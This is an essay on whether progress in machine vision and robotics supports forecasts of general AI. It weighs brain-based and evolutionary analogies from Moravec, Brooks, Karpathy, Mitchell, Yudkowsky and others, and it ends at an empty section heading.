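# Forecasting general intelligence from progress in perception and robotics, and the dispute over brain-based analogies for AI design

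## The argument from seeing and moving to thinking

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can learn and carry out the wide range of mental tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one and about what would count as evidence that it is close. Some forecasters look for that evidence in computer vision and robotics. They reason that animals took hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving but only a short while to become good at logic, so building a machine that sees and moves well is most of the work of building AGI. On this view, whatever the machine still lacks corresponds to a part of the brain, usually the frontal lobe, which is the front part of each half of the brain's outer layer. Critics answer that engineers build machines so differently from how evolution built brains that the brain's history and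 layout are a poor guide to what comes next.

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the forecasters' argument looks like this:

1. Perception and the control of movement make up much of what brains do.
2. Machines have recently gained a great deal in both.
3. What remains is small, or is similar in kind to what machines already do.
4. Therefore general intelligence is near.

Perception means turning raw sensor data, such as images, into information about objects and events. Robot control means choosing a robot's movements from moment to moment to achieve a goal. A robot clearing a table uses perception to detect a cup near the edge and control to close its hand around the cup. Neither includes judging whether the table needs clearing or whether the guests have finished.

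The roboticist Hans Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, gave perhaps the fullest version of the argument. He noted that early computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks but took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. He expected robots to develop through stages resembling animal minds. A lizard-like robot would run fixed programs, a mouse-like one would learn from reward and punishment, and a monkey-like one would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the things and people around it. Reasoning came last, and Moravec thought programmers had already written much of it, since the first AI programs reasoned almost as well as people in very narrow domains. However, the symbols in these programs had meaning only for the people who read them, so a diagnosis program, for example, needs a doctor to type in the symptoms. He expected that combining such a program with a robot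 whose simulator ties symbols to physical things would produce a machine that could abstract and generalise as people do. Moravec could regard this last step as short because it mostly involved joining the two together.

### How much of the brain sees and moves

Checking the first premise requires a rough map of the brain, most of which is in *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS). The cerebral cortex is the thin folded sheet that covers the brain's two halves. The occipital lobes, at the back of the head, contain the visual cortex. They process images from the eyes and link them with images in memory. The motor cortex is at the rear of each frontal lobe and helps to plan and carry out voluntary movement. The prefrontal cortex is in front of the motor cortex. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024), a proposal for software modelled on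 the brain, assigns it decisions, planning and the management of tasks. The cerebellum, in the hindbrain, coordinates movement, including learned movements such as playing the piano.

These are only the functions that textbooks usually assign, and the regions work together. Movement in particular depends on more than one region, since the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, help to start it. The frontal lobe also contains the motor cortex, so the popular claim that robots now move well and lack only a frontal lobe counts movement as both achieved and missing. Forecasters who say this presumably mean the prefrontal cortex.

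The share of the cortex that goes to seeing and moving depends a good deal on the species, the unit of counting and where the boundaries between areas are drawn. Vision takes up about half of the cortex in macaque monkeys but only 20 to 30 per cent in humans, according to *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems of the human and macaque*. For the macaque, *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* gives 54 per cent, with 11 per cent exclusively for touch and 3 per cent exclusively for hearing. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts the primary visual area at 1.5 per cent of human grey matter and the wider occipital zone at 22.9 per cent.

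The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places only 16 billion of them, or 19 per cent, in the cerebral cortex, while more than 50 billion are in the cerebellum. If the cerebellum is classed as a movement region, more than half of the brain's neurons are devoted to movement, even without counting the motor cortex. But *Small but Mighty*, an article on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, disputes that classification because the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded along with the cortex's association regions, which suggests a role in thinking too.

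The premise seems safe if worded with "much" but shaky if worded with "most". The monkey figure makes it look stronger than it is, because vision takes up a much smaller share of the cortex in humans, the species whose intelligence is in question. Even if accurate, the share of the brain that a function occupies may be a fair measure of how much hardware it takes but a bad measure of how hard it is to invent. By Moravec's account, the retina sends signals about a million regions of the image in parallel, which would take a great deal of tissue but only one circuit design, copied a million times.

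### What machines have gained

The second premise has the best support. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, can control a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips and adapt to a different robot body within hours. The same report adds that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots remain slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. It is therefore fair to say that machines have gained a great deal in seeing and moving, but not that the work is finished.

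Most of the recent gains come from neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each connection between units has a number, and together these numbers determine the output for a given input. Training adjusts the numbers automatically, over many examples or trials, until the outputs are good enough. A system's architecture is how its parts are arranged and connected, as distinct from its training data and the numbers it learns.

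Words like "neural" and "learning" make the comparison with brains feel more natural than it is, because they suggest a likeness before anyone has argued for one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She adds that the brain inspired neural networks only loosely, and that people can normally use what they learn in new settings, while trained machines often cannot. Experiments would have to show whether that last claim still holds, but her point about words has held up better.

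### What remains

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which contains two separate claims. The first is that the remainder is small. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", in a passage quoted by Mitchell, and in *The Universal Robot* he described rational thinking as a new skill, perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. The veneer passage adds that reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. This matters for a forecast because, if reasoning does depend on that knowledge, a machine that recognises objects by different means than animals do may not be able to support reasoning.

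Mitchell also revives an older objection, the "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described. The fallacy is to assume that a machine that does something remarkable has moved some distance along a line that ends at general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to treating a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards a moon landing. The objection shows that the distance already covered is no measure of the distance remaining, but it does not prove that the remaining distance is long.

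The other claim is that the remainder resembles what machines already do. *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, a post from the nonprofit Foresight Institute, defends this claim by arguing that the brain evolved to control a body, and that evolution tends to copy a structure that works and adapt it to the next task. Higher thought would then be reworked control machinery. When sceptics asked whether a blind paraplegic is not still intelligent, the author replied that of course he is, because his brain keeps all the machinery for the control he has lost. The post was a response to a reader, Tim Tyler, who held that controlling a robot is a different problem from intelligence and that games and puzzles test intelligence more purely.

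Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave a more modern reason in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can learn from sound, video or text. Karpathy likened it to a piece of cortex, which is also adaptable: experimenters have rewired an animal's visual and auditory cortex, and the animal still learned. If the cortex uses one general learning method everywhere, a machine that has found the method for vision has also found it for planning. A forecast that relies on similarity in kind therefore depends on whether the cortex works this way. Patel asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone whether it does, and he answered, "This is a huge question and we don't know."

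### Four forms of the argument

All this reasoning works by analogy. An analogy starts from a known case, the source, and applies it to an unknown case, the target. The mapping is the set of correspondences between their features. For example, Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, compare an electric circuit to a plumbing system. Plumbing is the source, the circuit is the target, and a mapping might pair water with current and pipes with wires. A conclusion about the target may still be false, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that it needs checking against what is known about the target itself.

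Forecasters who argue from seeing and moving to thinking have different starting points. The argument has four common forms, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| The inference | The source | The evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution took far longer over seeing and moving than over reasoning, so reasoning is the easier part. | The history of animal life | Dates for the steps, and a reason to think that evolution's time tracks engineers' effort |
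| A known piece of nervous tissue matches a known amount of computing, so the whole brain matches a multiple of that amount. | The piece of tissue, such as the retina | Measurements of that piece, and a reason to treat the rest of the brain as more of the same |
| Gains in vision and robot control carry over to other mental tasks. | Earlier cases in which gains carried over | Experiments in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another |
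| Machines have counterparts of some brain regions, so the regions without a counterpart show what is missing. | The anatomy of the human brain | Studies of what each region does, and tests of whether its supposed counterpart does the same |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks and Moravec both drew on the evolutionary timeline, and Moravec also used the retina to estimate the computing power of a whole brain. The claim about carry-over could be true even if every biological comparison failed, because it doesn't depend on how brains work. Proposals to build an artificial prefrontal cortex are based on the claim about missing regions.

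That last form is easy to apply, but people who use it can get different results. Karpathy recalled that after neural networks learned to classify images, people felt they had "a check mark next to the visual cortex" and asked about the other parts. His own tentative list now also ticks the prefrontal cortex, because models can write out their reasoning step by step. He sees no obvious counterpart for the hippocampus, which helps to store and retrieve memories, or for the amygdala, which he associates with emotion and instinct. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) also compares human brain functions with the state of AI research. It concludes that current models lack higher-order reasoning and long-term planning, which are roughly the functions usually attributed to the prefrontal cortex, so it in effect leaves that region unticked. The two lists differ on how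 well a machine must plan to count as having a counterpart to the region, and anatomy cannot settle that.

Karpathy distrusts analogies between animals and AI. He told Patel that evolution made animals, whereas companies train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He calls these models "ghosts".

### A route and a date

These forecasts tend to combine the claim that a route to general intelligence exists with the claim that someone will complete it by a certain time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes two meanings of "plausible" that help to separate these claims. A plausible conclusion may be one that deserves investigation, or one that has some degree of probability. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in their orbits and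 their light from the sun. The resemblance was a reason to investigate, but it gave no way to work out how likely inhabitants were.

Analogies with evolution are most useful as evidence that a route to general intelligence exists. Human intelligence arose in small steps, through a chain of animals that each managed to survive, and Moravec inferred that engineers could follow a similar path without any great new theory. Even if he was right, the analogy is not enough to predict when they will succeed. That requires estimates of how fast each remaining step will go, and with how much money and computing power.

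Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he thought a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of that decade no such programme was in prospect, and he extended his estimate to about twenty years. His later calculations pointed to 2020 or 2030, and then to about 2030. His confidence in the route hardly changed over those thirty years, but the dates moved with the price of computers, his estimates of the power required, and his guesses about what governments would pay for. The dates were also for the arrival of sufficient hardware, not of a program that makes good use of it.

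More cautious forecasts are no better supported. When Patel asked why general intelligence should take a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field, which may be a decent basis for a guess, but he didn't use his list of brain regions to reach it. Google DeepMind (2026) called Gemini Robotics 2 "an important milestone on the path toward solving AGI in the physical world", but the claim that there is a path doesn't by itself imply a date.

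A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reason. Language models have already departed from the expected order. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* identifies language as the one part of general intelligence that they have clearly solved, and they did so while robots still had trouble handling small objects. If machines reached general intelligence through language models around 2030, Moravec's date would be right, but his predicted progression from lizard to human would have had little to do with it.

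## What an analogy must specify before it can support a forecast

Critics of forecasting general intelligence from progress in perception and robotics usually object that the analogies are loose. A robot that clears tables resembles an animal in some respects, and the forecaster expects the resemblance to extend to thinking, often without explaining why. Sceptics have made this objection since the early decades of AI research, and their own record is mixed.

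### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, worked on machine translation in the early 1950s and came to doubt that computers would ever do it well. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes his term "first-step fallacy" as the assumption that if a computer does badly something no computer could do before, it will do it flawlessly with patience and further development. Bar-Hillel thought that the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

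In October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to illustrate this at a cybernetics conference by saying that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may not play the rest well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, had written a program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted to the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It made its early moves within a second or so, all standard opening moves. On the tenth move, he deliberately played something experts would not recommend. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then made such a bad move that Bar-Hillel was clearly going to win.

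Chess shows how an early success can mislead. Players worked out the standard openings long ago, so a program can play them by looking up the moves, but after an unusual move it has to evaluate the position itself. Its opening moves are poor evidence of how well it will play later because they depend on a different ability. Similarly, a robot might clear a table using abilities that are of little help in judging whether the table needs clearing.

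Later progress on both of Bar-Hillel's examples, though, counted against him. Chess programs now beat grandmasters, and Mitchell lists translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Hubert Dreyfus misjudged chess too. He argued that programs succeeded where they could count out possible moves and would fail where a player needs a sense of the whole board. Papert (1968) answered him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* with what he called "a budget of fallacies". Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* quotes one of his complaints, that Dreyfus dismissed any AI research that had not yet led to an intelligent machine. Papert likened this to judging aerodynamics researchers by whether they themselves can fly.

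Inferring failure from a poor start is no safer than inferring success from a good one. A first step also doesn't show which method will eventually succeed. Good machine translation took decades, and it came from neural networks trained on huge collections of text rather than from the methods he had tried.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell lists four fallacies that she thinks lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. Her list begins with the first-step fallacy, the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. One of her examples is the description of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence".

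The next belief is that tasks easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks hard for people are hard for machines. Moravec observed that arithmetic was easy for early computers and grasping blocks was hard, the reverse of the pattern in people. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Mitchell's example of the belief is a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She objects that a second of effortless perception may involve a great deal of unconscious work.

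The third assumption is that a name accurately describes what a program does or what a test measures. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", the labels programmers give to parts of a program as reminders of their intended purpose. A programmer who labels the main loop "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, takes for granted what he ought to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anybody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When programs beat the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, news outlets reported that AI was better than people at answering questions, although the test covered only a very limited version of that skill.

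Mitchell's fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once predicted that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks then had billions, but he was sure that "the hardware people" would close the gap. Mitchell answers that this leaves out the body, and cites psychologists who think that many abstract concepts depend on bodily experience. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she added a fifth fallacy, the assumption that intelligence can be described apart from the goals, biases and limits of any particular agent.

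Only some of these fallacies weaken the argument from robotics. Moravec can't have thought that seeing and grasping were easy, because he built his forecast on how hard they are. If anything, he made the reverse mistake of assuming that because some kinds of reasoning came easily to computers, the rest would too. The fallacy of ignoring the body doesn't apply to a roboticist either. The assumption of a continuum and the wishful names are more serious problems for the argument. McDermott's remedy is a good check on the names. If engineers call a robot's vision network G0034 and its planned new component G0035, instead of "visual cortex" and "frontal lobe", the robot no longer sounds like a brain with one piece missing, and the engineers have to explain what G0035 will do.

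### Resemblance without an explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, made a more general objection in two online posts in 2008. He disputed the idea that a neural network will be intelligent because, like the brain, it is massively parallel and built from neurons. He replied that artificial neurons barely resemble biological ones and that earthworms have neurons too. But his main point was that no law of nature guarantees that two things with one property in common will share another. For example, an alchemist can make lead yellow like gold by coating it with lemon glaze, but this does not turn it into gold.

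Yudkowsky contrasted this with how engineers explain things that work. A circuit board adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The Wright brothers could explain to somebody who had never seen a bird how their aeroplane stayed up. So he challenged anyone who expected intelligence from a neural network to explain, without mentioning the brain, how it would arise. He also argued that the designer of an adding circuit can look for the faulty step if it gives five for two plus two, but a designer who only copied the look of a brain has no particular step to check.

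The economist Robin Hanson replied that this amounted to advice to prefer better analogies. Things often resemble each other because similar causes produced them, so one similarity gives some reason to expect others. Hanson also doubted that forecasters do better when they reason in detail about causes, since their biases can easily influence such reasoning.

Other readers defended analogies as a source of guesses. Seeing birds flap their wings is a reason to try flapping wings on a machine, though not to assume they will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a guess that proved right. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on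 people confirmed this. The resemblance gave him a reason to run the tests, whose results justified using the drug. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* also distinguishes predictive from conceptual uses of analogy. The brain could therefore have been a good source of ideas for building neural networks but a bad guide to what they would achieve.

### The dispute after neural networks succeeded

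By the early 2020s, neural networks could hold a conversation and write working programs, and a reader who returned to one of the 2008 posts remarked that it had aged poorly. The reader quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky compared building a neural network and expecting it to think with building a computer shaped like a little person and hoping it would get up and walk.

His defenders answer that he was attacking one reason for believing that neural networks will lead to general intelligence, not the belief itself, which could be right even if the reason is bad. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 language model, to predict the next piece of text, which rewards competence in many subjects. One defender argued that if OpenAI had trained the same network only on chess, it would have resembled a brain just as much but would not have become competent in other fields.

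History partly supports the defenders. According to Mitchell, deep neural networks have existed since the 1970s but took off only around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The networks resembled the brain about as much in the decades when they achieved much less, so resemblance alone cannot have been sufficient, though it may have contributed. Engineers used the data and computing power on neural networks, and measuring how much the design mattered would require giving a less brain-like system the same advantages.

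Yudkowsky's critics still have a point, because he claimed more than his defenders suggest. In that passage he made an exception only for a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. Language models are nowhere near that similar, yet they do many things that most people in 2008 would have called thinking. He is still right that likeness guarantees nothing, but his exception was much too narrow.

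A critic has also accused Yudkowsky of arguing from the differences between AI and the brain. By the critic's reading, Yudkowsky's later writing held that training a huge network could not produce a mind with humanlike values, because evolution had shaped human brains by a very different process. Yudkowsky's own example of the aeroplane is a reason to distrust that inference. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, so a machine may have the same ability as its natural counterpart even if it lacks one of the counterpart's features.

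### A test for analogies

Hanson's advice to prefer better analogies only helps forecasters who can tell which ones are better. Bartha (2020) agrees with John Norton, a fellow philosopher of science, that there is no universal formula for identifying them. Counting similarities doesn't work because many of them are irrelevant. Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of swans and lines. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" follow the same logical rules, but if swans of one colour gather in groups, that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

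The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The source and the target must have observable similarities. In the source, those similarities must be causally connected to the feature being predicted for the target. And the target must not be known to lack any property essential to that connection. For instance, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because the theory of fluid flow depends on conservation.

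Bartha considers the demand for a known cause too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he predicted they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the attraction, yet his argument was reasonable. Bartha therefore asks for some clear connection in the source and a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference between the two cases matters if it would break the connection.

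Hesse's and Bartha's conditions decide whether a conclusion deserves to be taken seriously, which is less than a forecast needs. Franklin went on to write, "Let the experiment be made", and a forecaster must likewise say what he expects to happen and what would show that he was wrong. A forecast by analogy should therefore state five things:

1. The mapping, which pairs features of the source with features of the target.
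2. The causal reason, or at least the strong regularity, that connects the shared features to the predicted one.
3. The known differences between the two cases, and why they do not break that connection.
4. The predicted quantity, such as a date or a success rate.
5. The result that would count against the prediction.

Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon meets all of these requirements. In 1610 he saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. He matched them with mountain peaks on Earth, which the rising sun lights before the ground below. He had reason to expect the likeness to hold, because sunlight casts shadows in the same way in both places. The Moon differs from the Earth in many respects, but none that he knew of would change how light falls on a peak. He could also estimate the height of the mountains. If the points had not merged with the bright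 region as the sunlight advanced, he would have had to look for another explanation.

### Applying the test to the missing frontal lobe

The claim "vision works and movement works, so only a frontal lobe is missing" presumably pairs the visual cortex with an image-recognition network and the brain's movement areas with a robot's controller, leaving the prefrontal cortex without a counterpart. If only that is missing, every other region must already have a counterpart, but Karpathy went through the regions and found no obvious one for the hippocampus or the amygdala. The mapping also fits some current robots badly. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. If training has shaped the whole network to do this, it may have no separate vision and movement parts for a planning part to join.

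To give a causal reason, the forecaster would have to show that good sight and movement, together with a prefrontal cortex, produce general intelligence in animals. Monkeys see and climb very well and have a prefrontal cortex, but they cannot learn most of what people can. Something more specific must make the difference in humans. It might be the size of the prefrontal cortex, its connections, or something outside it. The forecaster has to identify it and explain why adding it to a machine would have the same effect.

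The regions of a child's brain develop together, whereas engineers can train a vision network by itself on labelled pictures. Mitchell describes how such networks can take shortcuts, picking up statistical patterns that give the right answer on the training data for the wrong reason. A network that recognises cups this way might match a person's score on test pictures and still be of little use to a planner when a cup is upside down in a full sink. Newer networks may rely less on shortcuts, but the forecaster needs evidence of that before treating machine vision as equivalent to the visual cortex.

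The claim also doesn't specify a quantity. "Only" suggests that the remainder is small, but that could mean few neurons, few years of research or little money, and one does not imply the others. A forecast based on the claim might be that adding a planning program to a particular robot will raise its success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 40 to 90 per cent by 2030.

As usually stated, the claim is also compatible with any result. If a robot with a new planning program still fails at housework, its builders can say that the program was not a good enough frontal lobe. The forecast with numbers could turn out wrong. A success rate that stayed at 40 per cent would count against it. So would a robot that reached 90 per cent through better training data alone, because then the robot would not have been missing a part.

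The claim meets none of the five requirements, so it can't support a forecast, although it may still be a reasonable suggestion about what to build next. Stuart Dreyfus's sceptical comparison of AI with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon also fails as a forecast. The monkey can't reach the Moon because trees end, but nobody has shown where the corresponding limit lies for AI.

### Whether structured analogies improve forecasts

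An analogy can meet philosophers' standards and still lead to bad forecasts, so tests of forecasting by analogy matter too. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts, and compared unaided judgement with a procedure for using analogies. Green describes the procedure in *Structured analogies in forecasting*. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as he can, rates how similar each one is to the conflict, and matches each case's outcome with a possible outcome of the conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers.

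Suppose a pay dispute could end in a strike, a settlement or arbitration. An expert recalls two earlier disputes. He rates the first as very similar to this one, and it ended in a settlement. He rates the second as only slightly similar, and it ended in a strike. The administrator would then have grounds to forecast a settlement, even if the expert himself expects a different outcome.

Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 per cent of forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

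The improvement from 32 to 46 per cent is substantial, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60 per cent figure calls for more caution because experts weren't randomly assigned to that group. Experts who can recall two good analogies may simply know more, or they may have been working on conflicts that were easier to predict. A related study counts somewhat against experience as the explanation. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. But that study measured unaided judgement, so it can't rule out that the 60 per cent group differed in some other way.

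It is doubtful whether these results carry over to forecasts of general intelligence. A conflict usually has a few possible outcomes, and history provides many finished conflicts to compare it with. General intelligence could arrive in any year or never. The only finished case is the evolution of humans, which involved no engineers or budgets and which nobody has experienced directly. An expert might have worked on chess programs or self-driving cars, but forecasters disagree about how similar those are to general intelligence.

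The procedure could still improve arguments from progress in perception and robotics. A forecaster who had to list several cases could not rely only on the evolution of the brain. He would probably have to include machine translation, which took decades, and self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020 but had not delivered when Mitchell was writing in 2021. Yudkowsky warned that comparisons with past cases are especially unreliable when the forecaster can choose the cases and has a motive to prefer some. A longer list would give him less freedom to choose, especially if someone else derived the forecast from it.

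## The argument from evolution

Only evolution has ever produced general intelligence, so forecasters who want a timetable for it often start there. Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), and Moravec each drew his own timetable from the history of life. Both concluded that once a machine can see and move well, reasoning should follow without much more difficulty.

### Brooks's timetable

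Brooks argued against colleagues who started from reasoning. Their programs described the world in symbols, so that a chair might appear only as something a person can sit on. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his complaint that this reduced a complex world to "a simple closed system", because the programmer had already picked out the facts that mattered. Brooks preferred to start with insects. An insect can fly and navigate with a hundred thousand neurons, and he didn't believe it could do complex symbolic mathematics with so few.

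Brooks dated the first mammals to about 250 million years ago, humans to about 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Humans have therefore existed for only about 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals, and writing for less than one part in 50,000. Brooks assumed that harder abilities take longer to evolve, and nearly all of evolutionary time went into developing the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He inferred that problem solving, language and reason must be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

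That sentence makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning. The second is that reasoning becomes simple once a creature can see and move, which suggests that engineers should build perception and movement first.

Writing doesn't really belong in the series, because people invented it and taught it to each other without needing a new kind of brain. Its rapid spread shows how fast people learn from each other, not how fast evolution can build a mind.

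### Moravec's replay

Moravec turned the same history into a rate. He assumed that nature ran its experiments at a roughly steady pace, and compared the growth of nervous systems with the growth of computer memory, matching one neuron to one bit. These are some of his pairs:

| Animals | Neurons | Years ago | Bits of computer memory | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | A few hundred | Over 570 million | A few hundred | About 1940 |
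| Early fish | About 100,000 | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million | Millions | 1965 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | Tens of billions | 2000 |

The top and bottom rows are about 540 million years apart for animals and 60 years apart for computers. Moravec concluded that engineers were "re-evolving mind" about ten million times faster than it first evolved.

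The pace was less steady than the table suggests. By Moravec's account, some dinosaurs already had several billion neurons 220 million years ago, and the largest brains then changed only slowly for about 150 million years. He also admitted that matching a neuron to a bit was arbitrary. If he had matched each neuron to a thousand bits, the rate would have been the same, but computers would have reached each animal's level about thirty years later. Computers took that long to go from 100,000 bits to 100 million. The comparison therefore can't be used to predict when computers will reach the human level.

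Moravec's comparison of computer memory with brains also measures size rather than ability. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more bits than the 100 billion neurons he gives for a human brain. In 2000, when computer memory had reached ape size on his scale, he called the processing power of his own robots "guppylike".

If machines were retracing evolution, Moravec also had to explain why they had started with arithmetic, one of the newest human skills. His answer to the paradox that bears his name was that people are terrible at arithmetic. Tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second, whereas a brain rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second, would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Those computers looked brilliant at arithmetic by comparison with people, and feeble at vision because people's animal ancestors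 had needed to see well to survive for hundreds of millions of years.

### Whether the paradox is true

Many people now use "Moravec's paradox" for a much broader claim, that tasks hard for people are easy for computers and vice versa. The online post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* attributes this version to selective memory. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, but people don't remember these cases because they aren't surprising. The post concludes that a task's difficulty for people is very weak evidence of its difficulty for computers.

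The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan developed this criticism in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He argued that a proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. He found no evidence that anyone had done this. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks on which neither has made much progress, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Excluding both groups guarantees that the remaining tasks will show the paradox.

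He also points out that people stopped citing computer vision as an example of the paradox after about 2012, when object recognition improved dramatically. The objection about the choice of tasks is hard to answer, but the vision example is weaker evidence against Moravec. He blamed the slow progress of robot vision on weak computers, so a breakthrough that depended on faster chips is roughly what he would have expected.

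Narayanan's doubts about reasoning matter more for the forecasts. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks, but these programs did well only when someone had fully specified the rules. Reasoning about everyday life or a legal case also takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the skills that underlie it. If so, Moravec was wrong to think that programmers had already written most of the last step.

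### What evolution spent its time on

Brooks's inference works only if the time evolution took to produce an ability measures how hard the ability is to build. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give several reasons to doubt this. Only a small part of natural selection favoured intelligence. Much of it acted on the chemistry that powers cells or on contests between immune systems and parasites, neither of which AI engineers need to reproduce. Selection can even work against intelligence. Cleverer animals may need more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning, so reasoning may have evolved late because it rarely gave animals a net advantage.

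Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to repair the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He argues that age alone doesn't make a skill hard to match. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange data much faster than people do. He thinks selection did little to improve communication because being good at it is of little use among animals that are bad at it. He therefore expects engineers to struggle most with skills that are old and also made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, whereas the kind of reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too new.

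Erdil's version of the argument is more plausible than Brooks's, but it supports a different conclusion. Long selection made animals extremely good at seeing and moving, so a machine has to be extremely good to match them. That doesn't show that merely useful vision and movement were hard to evolve. Brooks's insects, which get by on a hundred thousand neurons, suggest that a useful system can be fairly small.

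It is also unclear how much skill is inherited. Moravec wrote in 1988 that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would need about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much. Genes can therefore specify how a brain is laid out and how it learns, along with some instincts, but not the strength of every connection. Animals do inherit some skill, since a foal walks within hours of birth. But if people acquire most of their skill after birth, an engineer who found a good enough learning method wouldn't have to repeat a billion years of evolution.

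### Why a late step may be a hard one

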